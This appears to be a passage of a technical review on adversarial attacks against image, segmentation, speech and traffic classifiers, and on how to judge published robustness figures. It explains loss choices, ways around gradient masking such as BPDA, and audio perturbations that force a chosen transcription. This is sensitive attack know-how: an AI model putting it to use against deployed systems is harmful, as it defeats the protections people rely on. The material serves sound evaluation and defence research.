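Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the pixel to 0.69 doesn't change the encoding, so the gradient is zero.

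The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real system to get its output, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

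On a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding and a budget of 0.031, the developers' attack left 50% accuracy and the new one left 0%. When the network was also adversarially trained, the developers' attack left 80% and the new one left 30%, which is below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training without the encoding. The developers' own results had already suggested that their white-box attack was weak. It should have done at least as well as adversarial images made on a different network, but those images reduced accuracy to 67%.

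For long computations, the attacker can sometimes search over a different variable. If a defence moves every image to the nearest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs instead of the pixels. An ideal version of the defence would leave every candidate unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. In practice, Defense-GAN moved images imperfectly, so that attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used the smooth-substitute method and succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke only partially.

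## Using the margin loss where a model gives many outputs

A speech recogniser outputs a character for every short slice of sound, and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The attacker still adds a single perturbation, but each position now has its own margin, and the attack has to succeed at as many positions as it can. A street scene from the Cityscapes data set has 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so it has more than two million margins. The loss has to combine them into one number, and how it combines them determines which positions the attack focuses on.

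### Three positions and one perturbation

Suppose a model makes three decisions, each between the true class and one wrong class, and the attacker wants the wrong class every time. The attack has already succeeded on the first two decisions. The table gives invented logits and shows how strongly each loss pushes on the gap between them.

| Position | Wrong class's logit | True class's logit | Targeted cross-entropy | Untargeted cross-entropy | Margin cut off at zero |
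|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1 |

With targeted cross-entropy, a quarter of the total push goes to the two positions where the attack has already succeeded. With untargeted cross-entropy, more than 93% does, because the push at each position grows as the answer becomes more wrong. That growth is harmless when the model makes only one decision, since the attack can stop at the first error. When it makes three, the attack can keep raising the total loss by making the first answer more wrong while the third stays correct.

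The last column uses the targeted margin loss with κ = 0, summed over the positions as the earlier attack on dropout summed it over copies of a network. Because the loss is cut off at zero, only the third position contributes to the gradient.

A weakness of the summed margin is that it gives full weight to positions the attacker can't win. Suppose the true class leads by 1, 1 and 10 at three positions, and the attacker can change one pixel by an amount a between −2 and 2. The leads become 1 − a, 1 − a and 10 + 3a. At a = 2 the attack wins two positions, but the sum is 16 because the third lead has grown. At a = −2 the leads are 3, 3 and 4, so the attack wins nothing, but the sum is only 10. The attack therefore chooses a = −2, and a better search wouldn't help because this is the true minimum of the loss. Untargeted cross-entropy would choose a = 2, because its gradient is very small at a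 position where the true class is so far ahead.

An attacker can avoid this problem by weighting the positions differently or by ignoring the hardest ones. Attacks on speech and image models have used both methods.

### Speech recognition

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) replaced a speech recogniser's training loss with a margin loss for each frame. The attack targeted DeepSpeech, which splits sound into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. DeepSpeech then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, in that order, to produce the text.

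DeepSpeech is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative log of the summed probabilities of every frame-by-frame sequence that produces the phrase. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", lowering this loss also makes the A more certain, although only the X needs to change.

A margin needs a target character for every frame, and the phrase alone doesn't settle which frame holds which letter. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the attack with the CTC loss first and took the characters for each frame from its result. They then used the margins to look for a quieter perturbation, starting from the one they had. They also gave each frame its own constant c in the penalty formula. A single constant has to be large enough for the hardest character, and is then larger than the others need. (Their printed margin has its two terms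 in the wrong order, so that it is zero while the target trails and positive once it leads. The accompanying text describes the correct version.)

The test used 100 recordings with ten random target phrases each. With the CTC loss, the attack always succeeded, and the loudest point of the perturbation was on average 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording. With the margin loss, it was 38 decibels below, which reduced the perturbation's peak amplitude by a factor of about 2.2.

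This large gain is not due to the loss alone. The margin attack also started from a finished solution and used separate constants for the frames. Its goal was easier too, since its results reliably fool only greedy decoding, which picks the most probable character in each frame. Under beam search, which compares several sequences, the transcribed text often moved closer to the target phrase without matching it.

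The distortion also depended on how much the attacker required of each frame. When the target phrase filled every frame, the perturbation was only 18 decibels below the recording. Making the recogniser output silence took a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the recording. For silence, the attack succeeds on a frame if either the space or the blank scores highest, so the margin compares the higher of those two scores with the highest letter score.

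### Segmentation and the pixels already won

Researchers report the results of attacks on segmentation models using pixel accuracy or mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number labeled with that class in the prediction, the correct answer or both. The mIoU is the average of this value over the classes.

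PGD on the average cross-entropy is slow here. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used it to attack a network trained to resist attacks. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the network's mIoU was 28.5% after ten steps and 10.5% after 100. The paper found that misclassified pixels made up most of the loss, as in the untargeted column above. Ignoring those pixels didn't work well either, because some of them became correct again. SegPGD therefore gives misclassified pixels no weight at the first step, then raises their weight steadily until it nearly equals that of the correct pixels by the last step.

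Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proved limits on the cross-entropy gradient that explain the problem. For K classes, the squared length of a pixel's gradient with respect to its logits lies between

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² and (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

Both limits rise as the true class's probability p_y falls, so the most thoroughly misclassified pixels have the most influence. Two proposed replacements reduce this influence. Masked cross-entropy drops every misclassified pixel. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label, keeps all the pixels, but its gradient approaches zero as p_y does.

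A newer loss makes the balance adjustable. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use

Tsallis cross-entropy = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Lower values of q give more weight to pixels that the model still classifies correctly and with confidence.

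Treating the three positions in the first example as pixels shows how differently these losses divide the push:

| Loss | Pixel 1 (wrong by 4) | Pixel 2 (wrong by 1) | Pixel 3 (still correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.6% | 39.9% | 6.5% |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 47.4% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 15.6% | 66.9% | 17.5% |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.2% | 36.3% | 63.5% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

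Masked cross-entropy acts on the same pixels as the summed margin but weights them unequally. If the model classifies a pixel correctly with a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has a magnitude of only 0.001, so one pixel that the attack can't flip is less likely to stall it.

#### Robust accuracy by loss

Croce and colleagues gave each attack 300 steps. The next table shows pixel accuracy on a robust PASCAL VOC network that was 92.7% accurate on unaltered images. CosPGD is an older attack that weights each pixel by the similarity between the model's output and the correct label. The last column shows the worst result for each image across three attacks, which use the Jensen-Shannon loss and two forms of masked cross-entropy.

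| L-infinity budget (0-to-255 scale) | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.7% |
| 12 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 28.1% |

At a budget of 12, SegPGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 17 points. Some of that gap comes from the search method, because the two older attacks used fixed steps, while the newer losses ran with Auto-PGD, which started at twice the allowed budget and reduced it in two stages. Attacks that kept the budget constant sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss they used.

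The Jensen-Shannon and masked losses shared the same search, so differences in their results are easier to attribute to the losses themselves. The Jensen-Shannon loss was half a point stronger at the smallest budget, and masked cross-entropy was seven points stronger at the largest. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a large budget, the misclassified pixels end up far from the boundary and rarely revert, so the attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many stay close to the boundary, so the attack still has to push them.

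Matyasko and colleagues likewise found that no fixed q was best for every data set, network and budget. Their attack starts with q below zero and raises it towards 1 during the run. With the same search and number of steps, it ranked better on average than five other losses, though another loss could still do better on a particular network.

The best loss also depends on which metric the tester reports. Croce and colleagues divided each pixel's masked loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count for more. At a budget of 8, this made the attack weaker on pixel accuracy, which rose from 74.0% to 77.4%, but stronger on mIoU, which fell from 40.6% to 38.4%. Neither metric fully describes robustness, since Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found that small objects are often easier to attack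 even when the large ones in the same image are robust.

These experiments are good evidence for reducing the loss's weight on pixels where the attack has already succeeded. They don't show whether a summed margin would beat masked cross-entropy, because none of them ran both losses with the same search. Gu and colleagues list a "CW" attack, which left one Cityscapes network with an mIoU of 53.2%, while 100 steps of PGD left 13.0%. But they don't explain in the main text how they adapted the attack to segmentation, so its poor result is weak evidence about the loss.

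Some models don't provide a loss for each pixel. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that the Mask2Former architecture is one of these. Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than other models under 20 steps of PGD, and the paper concludes that it is "merely harder to attack".

#### The smallest perturbation for a whole image

A minimum-norm attack on a segmentation model must meet a condition at every pixel, and a search over one constant c can't balance millions of conditions. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) gave each pixel its own multiplier, which the attack adjusts at every step. The condition at each pixel is based on the DLR loss.

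The attack counts as successful once 99% of the pixels are misclassified. As it runs, it gradually drops up to 1% of the pixels, choosing those furthest from being misclassified. Otherwise the multipliers for those pixels would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. On Cityscapes, the attack needed an average L-infinity distance of less than one brightness level for every model tested.

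The attack did much less well on a more robust network. Croce and colleagues tested it on 160 PASCAL VOC images, and on 77% of them it couldn't cause 99% of the pixels to be misclassified within a budget of 32. Auto-PGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on every image and used only 300 steps, compared with 500 for the other attack. Using a separate multiplier for every pixel therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will find the smallest perturbation.

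### Network traffic and language models

Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, attacked classifiers that read a network connection packet by packet and judge each time whether it is malicious. The verdict is a single logit, positive for malicious traffic, so the logit itself serves as the margin. They minimised

distance + c · max( logit , −0.2 )

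The floor of −0.2 works like a confidence parameter of κ = 0.2 and is meant to keep small network delays from restoring the correct classification. The loss keeps pushing until the model gives the harmless class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. That is a thin safety margin, and Hartl and colleagues report no test of whether it is enough for real delays.

The attack found adversarial versions of about 80% of the malicious connections at acceptable distances. It did better than PGD using the training loss, and a larger budget hardly helped PGD. Hartl and colleagues take this as support for using logits, but with only two classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin point in the same direction for any single prediction. The advantage may instead come from the different distances the attacks used (L1, the sum of the absolute changes, against L-infinity), from gradients that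 vanish on confident predictions, or from how each loss weights the packets.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly compare margin and cross-entropy objectives as measures of robustness for language models that generate text, so it is still unclear which is better.

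## Judging a reported robustness figure

Suppose a paper on a new defence reports that its CIFAR-10 network keeps 60% accuracy against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8. That figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, so the reader has to judge how far a better attack could lower it. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a checklist of common flaws. They warn against applying it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

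### What to ask about the attack

The first thing to check is the loss, including whether the attack computed it from logits or from probabilities. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-attacked a group of published defences, most of which had flawed original evaluations. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images for five of these defences. The last column gives the result after Pintor's group corrected the original attack.

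| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Xiao and colleagues' network, whose output jumps | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Network with an extra class for attacks | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

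On the distilled network, cross-entropy found almost nothing and the DLR loss broke every image. On the last two defences, cross-entropy was much the stronger. The network with the extra class gives nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, which makes the DLR loss's denominator tiny. A paper that tried only one loss could therefore have missed most of the adversarial examples, whichever loss it was. (With 100 images, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by about ten points either way, so only the large gaps in the table mean much.)

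A robustness figure also depends on how the attack's targets were chosen. A success rate for randomly chosen targets makes a model look safer than an untargeted test would, because an attack that fails to move an image into one wrong class may succeed with another. Carlini and colleagues recommend running both kinds of attack because they can find different adversarial images.

An attack that starts from the original image clearly has too few steps if the number of steps times the step size is less than the budget. Seven steps of size 1, for example, can't reach the edge of a budget of 8. The guidelines say that white-box attacks with this budget and step size generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the data set, and that at least ten random starts have worked well. The diverse ensemble's developers had used ten steps of PGD. The ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 48%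 to 0% when the attack used 100 steps.

The attack should also return the best image it found. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the image from the last step, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. On Xiao's network, this error hid successful attacks on 23% of the images.

The final check is whether the developers fitted the attack to the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider it insufficient to run existing attacks with default settings, because the designers of those attacks tuned them on older defences. One sign of a poor fit is an adversarial example that fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself. In a test of JPEG compression as a defence, the developers attacked the network without the compression step, and this happened on 78% of the images. Robust accuracy was 74% in that test and 1% once the attack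 took the compression into account.

### Sanity tests

A model's accuracy should drop sharply when the perturbation budget is very large. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey. The network assigns a single label to the grey image, so it can be right on at most one class, or 10% of a balanced ten-class test set. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and accuracy should be 0%. Accuracy above these limits proves that the attack is missing adversarial examples. Minimum-norm results can be checked in the same way. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so a reported median distance above 9 must be wrong.

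Pintor and colleagues applied this test to six networks that their developers had presented as robust, five of them from the RobustBench collection. Auto-PGD with no limit on the perturbation still failed on two to five of ten images for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but the test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within a budget of 8. The failures justify trying another attack, but they don't show how much the reported figures would fall.

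Accuracy should also fall, or at least not rise, as the budget grows. If it rises, the search is failing at the larger budget, because every perturbation allowed at the smaller one is still available. For the same reason, an attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack. If it doesn't, the step size may be too large or the code may contain an error.

Doubling the number of steps should barely change the robustness figure. A clear drop means the attack had not finished, so the tester should keep doubling until the figure stops changing. A stable figure is less conclusive, because an attack with no useful gradient gives the same result after any number of steps.

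Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't, because they have more information. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this on each image as well as on average. If a random search or Square Attack fools the model on many images where PGD failed, the model is probably masking its gradients. If they fool few such images, that is less reassuring for a model with random parts, because gradient-free attacks tend to do badly on such models anyway.

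A large gap between losses is another sign of masking. If the margin loss leaves 40% accuracy and cross-entropy leaves 79%, as on Atzmon's network, the cross-entropy search has missed many adversarial examples, and the gradient checks described earlier can help explain why. A small gap doesn't rule out masking, because both losses fail when the logits' gradients are useless.

### Do comparisons between models survive more steps?

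Researchers may concede that their attack was weak and still claim that their model beat the others under the same attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested whether such comparisons hold under a stronger attack. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then attacked every model with 10 PGD steps and with 200, keeping the L2 limit on the perturbation at 0.25. The "budget" in the title is the number of steps.

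The encoder ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after ten attack steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between ten and 200 steps. Across all 42 encoders, the share of correct answers kept after ten steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so the ten-step test did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

A different number from the same short test did give a warning. For each image, Huang and colleagues record how far the true class's lead over its closest rival falls. They compare three falls:

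- the largest fall that the gradient at the original image predicts
- the fall after one large step
- the fall after ten-step PGD

They define drift as the extra fall in the true class's lead that PGD achieves beyond the single step, divided by the predicted fall. Suppose the true class leads by 3, and the gradient predicts that the lead will fall by 2. If one step lowers it by 1.5 and ten steps lower it by 2.5, the drift is (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5. The answer is still correct, because a lead of 0.5 remains, but the attack gained a lot from the extra steps and may gain more from the next 190.

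An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points between the short and the long attack. If a tester could run the long attack on only eleven encoders, the eleven with the highest drift would all be among these seventeen. Choosing by survival rate would find five of them, about as many as choosing at random. Running the long attack on fewer encoders saves computing time, since the long attacks took 41 GPU-hours in total and the short ones about two.

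The finding held with an L-infinity limit and when Auto-PGD with cross-entropy replaced the margin-based attack, but it mostly concerns ordinary networks. Huang and colleagues compared four robust encoders with ordinary ones of the same design, and the robust ones lost no accuracy when the attack increased from 10 to 200 steps at this small perturbation size. The study therefore gives little reason to expect rankings of adversarially trained models to change in this way. A tester can use high drift to choose which models to attack again, but not to predict their robust accuracy.

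### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on a real model, the tester usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid this problem by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists:

1. Take a test image and make two sets of randomly perturbed copies, one well inside the budget and one exactly at its edge. Add the original image to the inner set.
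2. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner images and one for the edge images. Skip the test image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the paper's own attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

Every edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this test for many images and require success on at least 95% of them. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to measure the attack's strength.

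The test detected the flaw in 11 of 13 published defence evaluations, all of which were known to be flawed. One of the 11 defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The code let part of the network keep adjusting during the attack. With that part frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

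In one of the planted test's two misses, the attack moved images away from the class the network predicted instead of the true class. This sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images it had already misclassified. The test can't detect this error because the new network always classifies the original image correctly.

The other defence the test failed to flag was Zhang and Wang's feature scattering. Random search already succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that more inner images would have made the test hard enough. The two-class design may be another reason, because it leaves only one possible target, whereas much of the overstatement of this defence's robustness disappeared only when the attack tried nine targets. The test can still expose problems with very large logits, because the new layer keeps them in the same range as the old one.

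For a defence with a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In one, the detector accepts all the planted examples. In the other, it rejects them, and the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The attack in a detector paper by Yang and colleagues scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

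### Combining attacks input by input

Papers often list several attacks and report a robust accuracy for each. Even the lowest figure can overstate the model's robustness, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The table shows two attacks on ten hypothetical inputs, all of which the model classified correctly before the attacks.

| Inputs | After attack A | After attack B | After both |
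|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | correct | correct |
| 4, 5 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 6, 7 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 8, 9, 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 30% |

If two attacks each fail on five of ten inputs, each gives a robustness figure of 50%. If both fail on only three of the same inputs, the model is robust on at most three, because an attacker who can run both attacks needs only one to succeed. The combined figure would be 50% if both attacks failed on the same five inputs and 0% if they failed on different ones, so readers can't work it out from the averages. A paper therefore has to combine the results for each input before averaging. For minimum-norm attacks, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance that any attack found for each input.

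Carlini and colleagues add that combining attacks in this way avoids a common confusion, in which model A looks better against one attack and model B against another. They also advise against adding near-copies of the same attack, because these fail on mostly the same inputs, so even many of them lower the combined figure very little.

### RobustBench and AttackBench

Two public benchmarks do some of this work. RobustBench ranks models, and AttackBench ranks attacks.

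*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that scores every model by its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same data and the same L-infinity or L2 budget. The paper reports evaluations of more than 120 models. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, and it flags a result as possibly too high when Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can miss a flawed result, because Square Attack may fail as well.

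*AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and allows each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. It then scores an attack by how close its curve of robust accuracy against budget comes to the curve for those best results:

score = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the best curve)

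The curves run from a budget of zero to the budget at which the best results reach 0% accuracy. The area of the box is that maximum budget multiplied by the model's accuracy on unaltered images. In the five-image example from the start of the report, the smallest working perturbations had a mean of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.06, so the area of the box is 0.06 and the area under the best curve is 0.03. The weak attack found perturbations twice as large, so the area under its curve is 0.044 and its score is (0.06 − 0.044)/(0.06 − 0.03), or 53%.

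For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% on average and ordinary Auto-PGD scored 97.5%. No attack reached 100% for any distance, which further supports combining attacks. Even a score of 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best of those tested.

The L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst attacks in the benchmark, scoring 62.5%. It found no adversarial example of any size for about 14% of the images. But the benchmark had shortened the attack to fit the limit of 2,000 passes, which allows about 1,000 steps, far fewer than Carlini's L2 code takes. The result is good evidence against using a shortened version, but we can't conclude much from it about the full procedure or the margin loss.

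On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 39.1% in its original code, which used cross-entropy, and 97% in another library, which used the DLR loss. The loss alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because the same two implementations scored about equally on CIFAR-10. A reader should check which code a paper used as well as which attack.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues cited AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench as work that made evaluations more reliable, but they used PGD for their own main comparison. Researchers still refer to RobustBench and AttackBench, though not every study runs them. Both benchmarks also accept new entries, so a rank quoted in a paper may be out of date.

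### When the test becomes the target

Anyone designing a defence can run AutoAttack as often as they like. If they try twenty versions and publish the one with the best score, they may have unintentionally selected a network that is more robust to AutoAttack's four attacks but not to others. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially for models that the benchmark has flagged.

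The usual reply is that AutoAttack is only a minimum test. It can show that a defence is weak but not that it is robust, so a defence that scores well needs further testing. Results from the planted test support this caution. For two defences, attacks from the AutoAttack collection greatly reduced robust accuracy but still failed to find enough of the planted examples, so stronger attacks probably exist. For one of these defences, by Mustafa and colleagues, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 8.16% and FAB reduced it to 0.71%.

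The reply justifies using AutoAttack to reject a defence. It justifies ranking models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point less convincingly, because such differences could come from how well each model happens to resist these particular attacks. The published version of *AttackBench* recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, which would make it harder to select models that happen to resist only the usual attacks.

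*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the separate objection that a budget of 8 is unrealistically large. At that budget, simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, and earlier detectors did much worse against attacks that tried to avoid them. The result is a reason to question the budget, but only weak evidence that a detector would stop a determined attacker.

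### Certified lower bounds

A certified bound is a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. One simple proof uses the same gap between logits as the margin loss. Suppose the true class leads every other class by at least 4, and a proof shows that none of these leads can shrink by more than 8 per unit of L2 distance. Then no perturbation shorter than 4/8 = 0.5 can change the predicted class. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 1.2, the distance to the nearest one is between 0.5 and 1.2.

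FAB makes a similar division, but it uses the slope at the current image, so it only estimates the distance. A proof requires a bound on the slope everywhere within the distance it covers. For a large network, that bound is often hard to compute or so loose that the guaranteed distance is tiny.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are available, but note that a proof covers only the images it was computed for, so a certified accuracy of 50% on a test set guarantees nothing about any particular new image. They wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than those with proofs. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues found that certified defences still trailed adversarial training.

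Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack compares a lower bound on robustness with an upper bound. If one network has a certified accuracy of 40% and another keeps 55% under attack, the first may still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be above 55% and the second's could be below 40%. It is fairer to run the same attacks on both networks and report the certified figure alongside the results.
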